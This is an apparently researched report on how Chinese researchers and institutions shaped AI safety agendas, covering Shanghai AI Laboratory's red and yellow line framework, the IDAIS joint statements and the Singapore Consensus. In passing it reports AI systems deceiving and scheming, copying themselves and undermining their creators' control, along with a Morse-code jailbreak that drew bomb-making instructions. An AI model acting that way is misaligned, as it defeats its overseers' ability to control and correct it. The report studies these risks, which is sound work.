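|---|---|
| AI systems | A sense of self, including awareness of how their actions affect others; the ability to infer what others think; empathy |
| Oversight | Automated tests that locate and explain misaligned values; safeguards that developers update as norms change; final decisions by humans |
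| Society | Respect for the privacy of AI, changes in the law and a willingness to revise human values |

Zeng and colleagues think this work has to begin while people can still control AI, and compare it to teaching a child. They draw on the sixteenth-century Chinese philosopher Wang Yangming to explain why human feedback is not enough. In their account, an untrained AI has neither good nor evil in it, and human data bring in both. Feedback is supposed to teach the AI to tell them apart, but they think that takes real understanding, which a system without a self cannot have. They also point out that morality in mammals grew out of care for offspring, and they want AI to develop concern for others in a similar way.

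Earlier work had already treated alignment as cooperative. In assistance games, which researchers at Berkeley developed, a machine is unsure what a person wants and learns it by working with that person, whose values stay the same throughout. In co-alignment, the person's values are meant to change, which alters what would count as solving the problem.

If a superintelligence persuades people to value privacy less, someone has to decide whether they have made moral progress or the AI has manipulated them. Zeng and colleagues offer no test for telling the two apart. The Peking University survey treats a recommendation system that shapes its users' preferences as an example of misalignment. Yang Yaodong and Chen Boyuan co-wrote both the survey and the co-alignment paper. Zeng and colleagues recognise that an AI that understands people well can also deceive them, so they keep human oversight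 and fixed red lines, even though they began from the claim that humans cannot adequately oversee a superintelligence.

Of the five contributions, co-alignment departs furthest from the problem as Western researchers stated it. It is still only a proposal, and it gives other groups the least to adopt because the paper contains no experiment or benchmark of its own. Chinese groups do not all share its approach. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024), from Tsinghua, keeps the idea of weak models supervising strong ones. Zeng's own group has also worked on more familiar problems. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) presents a set of tests for frontier risks.

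### The AI-45° Law and the two lines

In *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), written at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang, Lu and colleagues imagine a graph with an AI system's capability on the horizontal axis and its safety on the vertical axis. If both improve at the same rate, the system moves along a 45° line. They believe AI has fallen far below this line and call the result "crippled AI".

The "law" is a principle rather than a measurement, since neither axis has a unit. Gaining ten points on both a coding exam and a safety test makes a 45° line only if the tests use the same scale. The paper's two lines below the diagonal had more practical influence. The red line marks catastrophic outcomes that no system may reach, and the yellow line gives early warning. Yang and colleagues took the red line from a statement by an international group of scientists, and they describe the yellow line as an extension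 of Anthropic's scaling policy, under which a more capable model needs stronger safeguards.

In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI turned the lines into the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) explains how it works. Assessors consider where people use a model, who might cause harm with it and what it can do. For example, a model's skill at writing malicious code is more dangerous if criminals can use it against hospitals with outdated software. Assessors identify an unacceptable outcome (the red line) and specific scenarios that could lead to it (the yellow lines). They then place the model in one of three zones:

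- **Green:** developers may release the model as usual and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** developers need stronger safeguards and must control its release.
- **Red:** developers must suspend development, release or both until they have reduced the risk.

### Tests of 18 models, and the 2026 update

The laboratory tested 18 models from seven developers in the first half of 2025, and none reached the red zone. Eight of the models were Chinese, and the others came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral.

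| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Most models may be in the yellow zone |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models in the yellow zone |
| Deception and scheming | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models green, some reasoning models yellow |
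| Collusion between AI agents | No zone |

Shanghai AI Lab could not rule out that models had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical weapons. It did not assign collusion a zone because a model's abilities alone do not determine how dangerous it is in a group. Newer models had lower safety scores than older ones on cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had earlier drawn wide attention to self-replication with a study reporting that existing AI systems could copy themselves.

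These results are out of date because developers have since released far more capable models. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) tested 13 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven risks. The models solved easy and moderately hard hacking tasks but failed those that needed long planning. Training a model on data with just 1–5% flawed examples was enough to make it dishonest in unrelated areas.

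Liu and colleagues also tested remedies, which the 2025 report had not emphasised. One kind of training reduced the effect of manipulation on a model's opinions by up to 62%. Safety reminders in the prompt did little to help agents that learn unsafe behaviour from their own stored memories and tools, a problem the group calls "misevolution". The update puts less emphasis on rating models, and its overview table no longer places each test in a zone.

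### Comparison with Western developers' frameworks

The Chinese framework and those of Western AI companies have similar stages but different authors and powers.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Western developers |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A government-backed laboratory and a social enterprise | The company that builds the models |
| Models | Frontier models from any developer | The company's own |
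| Thresholds | Warning scenarios and unacceptable outcomes | Mostly levels of dangerous capability |
| After a bad result | The developer decides whether to act | The company has committed itself to act |

OpenAI's 2025 rules, for example, also had two thresholds. A model with "high" capability needed safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability needed them during development as well. METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample framework for developers based mainly on the European Union's code of practice. It begins with identifying and analysing risks, as the Chinese framework does. Shanghai AI Laboratory also used some of the same tools, including testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute and a set of hacking challenges from Stanford.

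The frameworks differ more over persuasion. Shanghai AI Laboratory treats it as a frontier risk and placed most models in the yellow zone on persuasion, whereas OpenAI stopped tracking it in its framework in April 2025. Tracking persuasion fits the laboratory's concern with "societal stability", which Chinese officials share. Outside China, Google DeepMind added a similar risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework that September.

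As an outside body, Shanghai AI Laboratory can compare competitors by the same standard, but it cannot make OpenAI or Anthropic suspend a model in the red zone. A Western company's framework covers only its own models, and the company judges its own results, but it can stop a release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) proposes criteria that would suit both approaches. They favor frameworks that justify their choice of risks and describe the expertise, time and access of the people who look for new risks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) compares company frameworks with international risk management standards, which the Chinese framework also draws on.

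There is little evidence that groups outside China have adopted the Chinese framework. A Tsinghua web page describes the test report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but names none. Concordia AI was one of 16 organisations that wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a list of research problems, in a project led by an Oxford institute. Its participation does not show that its co-authors use the framework's yellow lines.

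There are more signs of demand for outside safety testing within China. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia AI designed and ran the tests, and DeepSeek had no right to change the findings. The two agreed in advance on a payment that did not depend on the results.

### Thresholds for models that nobody can recall

In November 2026 Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, applied the framework to open-weight models, which anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) adopts the red and yellow lines of the earlier framework's second version, which covers cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. Many of that version's safeguards assume that a developer can restrict access, watch for abuse or withdraw a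 model, none of which is possible once the weights are public.

Tse and colleagues conclude that warning thresholds must be lower for open-weight models than for models that stay on a company's servers, because someone can remove the safeguards from a downloaded copy and pass it on. If the safeguards on a company's website stop 95 of every 100 attempts to get help with a cyberattack, all 100 may succeed with such a copy. The developer therefore has to judge an open-weight model almost as if it had no safeguards. Tse and colleagues also add a fourth factor to the assessment, society's ability to withstand an attack.

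Their list of risks leaves out loss of control, because they see no substantial evidence that releasing the weights increases this risk. This is open to dispute, since a developer can shut down a dangerous agent running on its own servers but not copies on other people's computers.

Elasticity is one possible explanation of why safeguards on open-weight models are so weak. Researchers in Britain and the United States had debated the release of model weights for years, but Tse and colleagues argue that nobody had yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. If they are right, this is the problem in recent Chinese work most likely to have been first stated in this form in China. A plausible reason is that many open-weight models are Chinese, including six of the seven in the laboratory's 2026 tests. The framework also had foreign input, through workshops in Paris and Shanghai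 and comments from researchers abroad. Foreign developers have had only a few weeks to decide whether to use its thresholds.

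## Joint statements by Chinese and Western scientists

Shanghai AI Laboratory took its idea of a red line from a statement that scientists and other experts signed in Beijing in March 2024. More than half of the signatories worked in China. They signed it at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series that has produced five joint statements since 2023. IDAIS is a track 2 dialogue, in which experts from different countries meet unofficially to discuss a matter between their governments. Its statements are good evidence that some leading Chinese and Western scientists worry about the same dangers, but weaker evidence of who defined those dangers.

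### Signing, drafting and originating

A signature shows that the signatory publicly endorsed a text, and sometimes little else. For example, Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement of September 2024. According to IDAIS, she joined the meeting on its second day, when the scientists presented policymakers with a text based on the first day's discussions.

People who draft a joint statement have more influence than those who only sign it, because they choose what it says and how strongly. They may still be summarising ideas that others published years earlier. A researcher originates a concept by being the first to state it in a form that others then use, and can do so without attending the meeting. Signing a statement therefore counts as presence. Drafting one can reframe a problem if the new wording changes what other people measure or study.

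### The five meetings

Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua convened the first meeting. Most of the organisers, however, were Western. According to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023), the non-profit FAR.AI ran the meeting with Russell's research centre, CHAI, and the Ditchley Foundation in England. Two people who had worked on it, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which has hosted every later meeting. The forum is an American non-profit that takes no money from corporate AI labs.

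| Meeting | Partners of the organisers | Signatories working in China | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | CHAI, Ditchley Foundation | 4 of 19 | Registration, audits and spending on safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | 13 of 24 | Red lines |
| Venice, September 2024 | Berggruen Institute | 11 of 31 | Emergency plans, safety assurance, verification |
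| Shanghai, July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | 15 of 32 | Deception and loss of control |
| London, April 2026 | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | At least 2 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The counts use the employers named in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Another version of the list differs by a name or two.

The Chinese signatories of the Oxford statement were Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi and BAAI's chairman, Zhang HongJiang. Bengio, Russell, Dawn Song of Berkeley and Max Tegmark of MIT also signed. The signatories wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies, and to require outside audits of frontier developers. They asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also wanted red lines that would trigger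 an immediate shutdown, but did not name any. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (CHAI, 2023) includes the full text.

Five months later, in Beijing, a larger group named the red lines. First-time signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Canada-based pioneer of neural networks, as well as Xue Lan, Fu Ying, Huang Tiejun, Yang Yaodong and the head of the Chinese developer Zhipu. The group also proposed that access to world markets depend on an international audit of each country's AI rules. The next day they presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

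Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue and Fu also signed the Venice statement, joined by Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist. They called on states to agree on emergency plans for AI incidents, require developers to prove that powerful models are safe, and fund research on checking other countries' claims about their AI.

In the Shanghai statement, the signatories warned that some existing AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They called for safety assurance from developers, red lines that others can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design. Concordia AI points out that earlier statements had placed such risks mostly in the future. The signatories included Hinton, Yao, Dan Hendrycks, two CAICT officials, and Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who co-authored the study on AI systems that copy themselves.

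The London statement of April 2026 deals mostly with people's misuse of AI. Its signatories predicted that groups with minimal resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), they asked for legally binding thresholds that would delay the release of dangerous models. They also wanted developers to filter hazardous biology out of the training data of open-weight models, and governments to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The statement mentions loss of control only in a warning about later risks and does not use the phrase "red line".

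### Where the Beijing red lines came from

The full text of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five lines. All of them had precedents in English.

| Red line | No AI system should… | Earlier work in English |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | The British mathematician I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965; American evaluators tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself before its release in 2023 |
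| Power seeking | act to increase its power and influence unduly | The American researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to acquire resources |
| Assisting weapon development | substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | Anthropic's scaling policy of September 2023 required stronger safeguards for models that could help people cause catastrophes |
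| Cyberattacks | be able to carry out by itself cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or similar harm | OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 tracked this ability |
| Deception | be able to mislead its designers or regulators consistently about whether it might cross the other lines | An American-led group described in 2019 how a model might behave well only while in training |

The March 2024 Beijing statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety set out five red lines for AI. Four of them had already appeared together in "Model evaluation for extreme risks", a May 2023 paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio. The paper listed dangerous capabilities to test for, including deception, cyberattacks, help with weapons and the ability of a model to spread copies of itself.

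Chinese scientists had also written about one of these dangers before the dialogues began. A 2021 article by Gao Wen and colleagues warned that a self-improving system would lead to catastrophe by default, according to *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024). Sheehan considers the arguments "not especially novel". The article matters more as evidence that a prominent government adviser took the problem seriously.

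The Beijing group's contribution was to frame the limits as bans. Under the American companies' policies, a model that could help someone build a biological weapon needed better safeguards, whereas the Beijing text rules out any system that gives substantial help of this kind. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave room for disagreement about when a system has crossed a line. A system crosses the line on power seeking only when it acts, but it crosses the line on cyberattacks as soon as it is able to carry them out, even if nobody has asked it to.

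The ban had some influence in China, where Shanghai AI Laboratory built its framework around red lines and the Fudan group tested models for self-replication. On the test's third question, the case for agenda-setting is weak because Western developers and evaluators were already studying these dangers.

### Where the Venice framework came from

The Safety Assurance Framework in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) has four steps:

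1. States and experts set early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line.
2. A developer whose model stays below them needs to do only limited testing.
3. A developer whose model exceeds them submits a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. Independent experts may have to approve it before training or release continues.
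4. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release, and automatic checks shut it down if someone uses it in conditions that the safety case did not cover.

The signatories described the thresholds as building on responsible scaling policies, a type of commitment that Anthropic had introduced, and described safety cases as common practice in other engineering fields. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines* reports that governments had also agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to develop shared risk thresholds. The idea of placing the burden of proof on developers goes back at least to the Oxford statement.

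The framework joined these pieces and gave governments the final say. A company that writes its own scaling policy can also weaken it, whereas the Venice signatories wanted developers to convince a national authority that their systems were safe. They also wanted countries to recognise each other's frameworks, so that an American and a Chinese regulator could compare safety cases.

### Possible Chinese contributions

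Of the ideas in the joint statements, AI safety as a "global public good" seems the most likely to have come from Chinese researchers. In economics, a public good is something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, such as a lighthouse, so people tend to underfund it. Xue Lan was the lead drafter of a July 2024 report from Shanghai AI Laboratory that applied the idea to AI safety. The report proposed that governments pay for risk-assessment tools and share the tools widely. Two months later Xue signed the Venice statement, which has "global public good" in its title and calls for global research funds.

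However, the phrase already appears in the English text of the earlier Oxford statement, which Xue did not sign. The Chinese text of that statement translates it as 共同利益 ("common interest"), which loses the economic meaning. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) translates the phrase in the Venice statement as 全球公共产品, the usual economic term. This suggests that the phrase entered the dialogues in English and that Chinese policy scholars then developed it, which would make it a modest case of reframing.

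Early-warning thresholds are a weaker candidate for a Chinese contribution to the statements. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed yellow warning lines in July 2024, and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement. But the laboratory credits Anthropic's policy for the idea, and the Seoul agreement predates Zhou's proposal. Chinese participants may also have asked for the Beijing statement's passage on broad access to the benefits of AI, which fits their government's diplomacy. Western developers had made similar promises, however, so the passage alone doesn't show who proposed it.

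### Between the dialogues and Chinese policy

According to Sheehan, academics in China usually have more say in technology policy than company executives do. The Chinese participants may therefore be able to influence the government, and several of them had worked on policy before the first dialogue.

Xue chaired the committee that advised the science ministry on AI ethics in 2021. In its norms, the committee asked that AI always remain under human control, a phrase that reappeared in Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, led work on a set of AI principles in 2019 and runs a Tsinghua centre that holds security talks with American think tanks. Zeng has briefed the UN Security Council on the risk of extinction. Yao has less policy experience but great prestige. Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his scientific work.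 At that year's World AI Conference, Yao warned that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

There is some evidence of the participants' influence, but little detail. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports Zhang Ya-Qin's statement that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference when making policy. As a convenor, Zhang has an interest in saying so, and gave no examples. A news report relayed in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* interpreted the presence of officials in Beijing as tacit endorsement.

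Other evidence suggests that the leadership also listens to people outside the group. Gao Wen and Zheng Nanning, who have each briefed the Politburo on AI, signed none of the first four statements, but Zheng warned in July 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could escape human control. In an interview with China Media Project, an expert on Chinese AI policy described Yao as one of the scientists the government listens to most, but had not seen his name linked to the Politburo study sessions.

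Similar wording in a joint statement and in Chinese policy does not necessarily mean that one influenced the other. In 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Venice signatories had asked for much the same. But the Party's plenum had used "monitoring, early warning" for biological hazards two months before Venice, so officials may have taken the language from disaster management rather than from the scientists.

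### How CnAISDA was formed

The same circle created the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that represents China among national AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues reconstruct its origins from interviews and Chinese documents. After Britain and the United States announced their institutes at Bletchley, some Chinese experts wanted one for China. Tegmark raised the subject at a BAAI conference in June 2024, and several of them responded warmly. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed for the role, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

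Meanwhile, other countries formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes without China. The network met in San Francisco in November 2024, and its founding members included Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. CnAISDA did not launch until February 2025, at a side event of the Paris summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua hosted the event with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao heads, and Fu presented the new body to the public. Because CnAISDA was set up as a network, the government did not have to choose among the competing groups.

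CnAISDA's launch document borrows from the dialogues. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models", and CnAISDA wants the international community to be "able to curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese text is even closer to the Beijing wording. The document also adopts red lines and "early warning thresholds" for AI that may threaten humanity, though the Chinese version mentions early warning but not thresholds.

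The founders also added priorities that are absent from the Beijing and Venice statements. They put the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, asked leading countries to help others test and govern AI, and named disinformation as a danger. The word "safety" comes before "development" in the body's English name but after it in the Chinese name.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), who had earlier written the Carnegie study, found in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute, by comparison, began with £50 million a year and over 100 staff. An official of China's national planning commission confirmed in July 2025 that CnAISDA had government support, but Elmgren and colleagues concluded that it had taken little substantive action against global risks. They saw more promise in the testing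 done by its members, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory. CnAISDA thus lets Chinese experts take part in international talks but gives them little means of producing research that could change what other institutes study.

### Shared definitions or prior agreement

On one view, the dialogues produce definitions that neither side had before. The borrowing in CnAISDA's document and Shanghai AI Laboratory's use of red lines support this view. The dialogues now also include people from CAICT and Chinese companies, who have more influence over how developers test models than philosophers or retired diplomats do.

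Alternatively, the organisers may gather people who already agree. Zeng had signed a statement on the risk of extinction five months before the Oxford meeting. Yao and Xue wrote a paper with Bengio and Hinton in October 2023 that already contained the demand for a third of research spending. At least six people signed all of the first four statements, and several also sit on the steering committee of the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). According to Silicon UK, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord found "remarkable agreement" in Beijing, as one would expect if the guests agreed before they arrived.

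Scientists who sign the same statement may also still disagree, and signing may have little effect. Fu publicly disputed Bengio's warnings about open-source models when CnAISDA launched, five months after both had signed a statement in Venice. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, signed the Shanghai statement on systems that undermine human control. Four months later, CAICT's report still ranked loss of control below data leaks from chatbots.

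Prior agreement explains more of the content of the Beijing and Venice statements, since nearly every concept in them already existed in English. But people can agree about a danger without using the same terms for it, and the dialogues seem to have helped Chinese institutions settle on terms such as "red line". The dialogues have therefore probably done more to spread definitions than to create them.

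There is little public record of the drafting. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) says that participants drafted and signed the text over three days. The declaration is long and technical enough that someone probably prepared a draft beforehand. Tsinghua AIR calls the declaration's English version the "original" and the Chinese one an official translation, so at least the final text was in English.

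The Venice statement exists in two versions. In the one Gardels quotes in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, research funds should eventually reach a third of spending on AI research and development. In the other, the target is only "a significant fraction". The versions also define a safety case differently, one as a demonstration that the probability of harm is low and the other as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community. Neither version shows who made the changes or which came first.

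Dated drafts showing who made each change would answer much of the question of how far Chinese scientists shaped these statements. If the Safe AI Forum wrote the first draft and Chinese participants altered only a few phrases, they mainly endorsed others' framing, but if one of the red lines began in a Chinese memo, or a Chinese objection changed how the group defined deception, they helped define the problem. Rejected proposals would be just as informative, because a request to put the United Nations at the centre may have failed in Venice before it appeared in CnAISDA's document.

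To find out whether anyone changed their mind, which drafts would not show, the organisers could ask participants to rank risks and define key terms privately before and after a meeting. A list of people who declined to attend or sign would show how far the consensus depended on who was invited. Comparing meetings would also help. In 2025 Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, who had both signed IDAIS statements, issued a joint statement for AIR Net (2025) at a conference of a Beijing-based alliance of science organisations. If the same people chose different problems under a Chinese host, the choice of organiser would matter as much as who signed.

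## Who writes the international safety reports and research priorities

Scientists also write longer documents for governments, summarising the evidence on AI risks or listing what researchers should study next. Unlike the statements from the dialogues, most of these documents show who wrote the text, who only commented on it and where each contributor works.

### Control over a document's agenda

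A report can have 100 contributors and still follow the ideas of five. Setting the agenda of such a document means controlling three things:

- The first draft matters because reviewers mostly respond to what is on the page. They correct a claim or ask for a caveat more readily than they propose a new chapter.
- The classification determines which problems get a section of their own. A problem that fits none of the headings tends to end up as a sentence somewhere.
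- The list of sources limits what the writers are likely to find. If they start from ten earlier agendas, they will mostly repeat the problems in those ten.

Suppose a reviewer wants a report to cover household leakage, the hypothetical privacy problem from Dhaka. A short comment may be enough if the draft has a chapter on privacy, but if the writers have decided to leave privacy out, the reviewer has to persuade them to reconsider, probably a few weeks before publication.

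The people who write these documents have limited control over the field, because researchers can ignore what they recommend. But governments commission or host the documents, and the writers hope funders will follow the recommendations.

### The division of labour in the *International AI Safety Report*

Governments at the Bletchley summit asked for a shared survey of the evidence, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition. The table counts contributors by where they work and panel members by the country that nominated them.

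| Role | Number | Non-Western | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 0 | Oversees the report and has final responsibility for it |
| Writers | 33 | 1 | Write the text and, under the chair, decide what it contains |
| Expert Advisory Panel | Nominees of 29 countries and 3 organisations | 17 of the countries | Gives technical feedback on the full draft |
| Senior advisers | 24 | 4 | Comment on the full draft |
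| Secretariat | 14 | 0 | Supports the chair and the writers |

The 17 countries include China, India, Japan, Brazil, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and Türkiye, which could also count as European. The three organisations are the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The United States is not among the nominators, although more American than Chinese institutions employ the writers.

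More than half of the nominating countries are non-Western, but only one of the 33 writers (3%), Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, works at a non-Western institution. Thirty others work at institutions in Europe or North America, more than 20 of them in the United States or Britain, and two give no institution. One of those two, Stephen Clare, was joint lead writer with Carina Prunkl of Inria, a French research institute. The three chapter leads work in Germany, Britain and France.

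Panel members also see the text late. Outside specialists review early drafts of the chapters before a consolidated draft goes to the panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues, the writers consider all the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate". A nominee from Nairobi can point out that a claim about AI use in Kenya is wrong, but the writers decide whether the report has a section on the subject.

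The senior advisers include Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, and one researcher each from Brazil and Chile. The 18 companies that reviewed the draft include firms from Rwanda, Kenya, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. This is surprising because the writers cite technical reports by DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, which did not get to comment on how the writers used their work.

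The biggest decision about the 2026 edition was to narrow its scope to "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It sorts these into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. The 2025 edition had also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio explains in the foreword that careful analysis is most useful at the frontier because uncertainty is greatest there, and that a UN panel would cover broader concerns. Nominees who cared most about privacy or bias therefore had less to comment on than a year earlier.

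India's minister for information technology, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote another foreword. He argues that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness, and that fair access to computing power and data is essential. The foreword gives these concerns prominence, but it carried no authority over the chapters that follow.

### How the 2025 Singapore Consensus came about

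Singapore's government organised a conference in April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical research. According to *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft, which went to all participants for comment. More than 100 people from 11 countries then met on 26 April, and the organisers revised the text several times in response to written and spoken comments. The final version is dated 8 May, twelve days after the meeting, which left time to add problems and correct definitions but hardly enough to reorganise the document around a different scheme.

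The committee was more mixed than the writing team of the *International AI Safety Report*. Three of the committee's eight members worked in Asia: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin at Tsinghua, and Luke Ong at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Xue and Zhang helped to prepare the first draft, but the five writing coordinators were two Singaporean officials and three researchers at MIT and at Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal.

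Song and colleagues sort research into three areas:

- Risk assessment measures how severe and how likely a harm is, for example by testing whether a model helps people carry out cyberattacks.
- Development covers the building of safe systems. Researchers specify how a system should behave, design it accordingly and verify that it does so.
- Control means monitoring a finished system and intervening when it misbehaves.

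The areas overlap. For example, a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons belongs to development if the filter counts as part of the system, and to control if the system is only the language model.

Song and colleagues took their classification from the first *International AI Safety Report* and from safety engineering, and they link each area to a chapter of that report. The 2023 Peking University survey would have suggested a different classification. It treated governance by companies and regulators as half of the work of checking alignment, whereas the Singapore text excludes policy research and uses "alignment" to mean making AI behave as intended. The survey was among the sources but had no visible influence on the classification.

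In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article for the OECD, Singaporean officials who worked on the Consensus call it a "living document". They want research to take Southeast Asia's needs into account and mention that the region also faces governance questions that the Consensus does not cover.

### Where the thirteen earlier agendas came from

Besides the *International AI Safety Report*, Song and colleagues name thirteen earlier lists of problems or risks that they drew on. Sorted by where the lead authors worked, they are as follows:

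- United States (6): research directions from Anthropic, OpenAI's account of its approach to safety, government guidelines on misuse, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* from Berkeley, MIT's database of AI risks, and a list of open problems in technical governance led from Stanford with Oxford.
- Britain (4): the AI Security Institute's funding priorities, Google DeepMind's plan for the safety of artificial general intelligence, an earlier DeepMind survey of harms from language models, and a Cambridge-led list of challenges in aligning such models.
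- Canada (1): a 2024 article in *Science* on extreme risks, led by Bengio.
- China (2): the Peking University survey, and *Trustworthy AI: From Principles to Practices*.

Besides the Peking University survey, the list probably includes another Chinese-led agenda, *Trustworthy AI*. That paper came from the research arm of JD.com, a Chinese online retailer, and its last author, Zhou Bowen, now directs Shanghai AI Laboratory. This classification is less certain than the others because JD.com also employed researchers in California. None of the thirteen agendas came from India, Japan, Africa or Latin America.

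The result depends on the counting rule. The Emerging Technology Observatory counts a paper for a country if at least one author is from there. Under that rule, China would have at least three of the thirteen, since Yao and Xue co-wrote the article in *Science*. The Peking University survey would also count for Britain and the United States.

Being on the list did not guarantee much influence. Song and colleagues return to only three of the thirteen agendas in the body of the text, those from Anthropic, Cambridge and Stanford. The ten they never mention again are the two Chinese agendas and eight Western ones, including those from OpenAI and the British government.

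About ten of the 148 entries in the full bibliography have a lead author who worked at a Chinese institution. That is roughly 7%, compared with China's 12% share of safety papers under the Observatory's looser counting rule. Most of the Chinese works supply evidence or a method under an existing heading. For example, Song and colleagues cite a study led from Shenzhen to show that testers can miss a dangerous behaviour before release. In that study, a chatbot gave bomb-making instructions when asked in Morse code.

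Zeng Yi's work comes closest to contributing a research problem of its own. Song and colleagues cite two of his group's papers, one of them on co-alignment, when they ask, in a single sentence near the end, how institutions should adapt as AI systems act as autonomous entities and are perhaps recognized as such.

### New drafters and new problems in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), published in July, updated the previous edition after a second meeting in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the meeting. The number of people at Chinese organisations grew most in the roles with the most control over the text.

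| Role | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning or steering committee | 8, of whom 3 non-Western (2 in China) | 14, of whom 8 non-Western (5 in China) |
| Writing coordinators | 5, of whom 2 non-Western (none in China) | 7, of whom 4 non-Western (2 in China) |
| Individual contributors | 106, of whom 13 in China | 94, of whom 14 in China |

The contributor figures count all staff of Chinese companies as working in China, though some may work elsewhere. Three of the coordinators were lead writers: Stephen Casper of Harvard, Sören Mindermann of Cambridge and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI. Ng was another coordinator, so two of the coordinators were from Concordia AI. The committee's role also seems to have changed. In 2025 it designed the consultation draft, while in 2026 it received the text for comment along with the conference participants.

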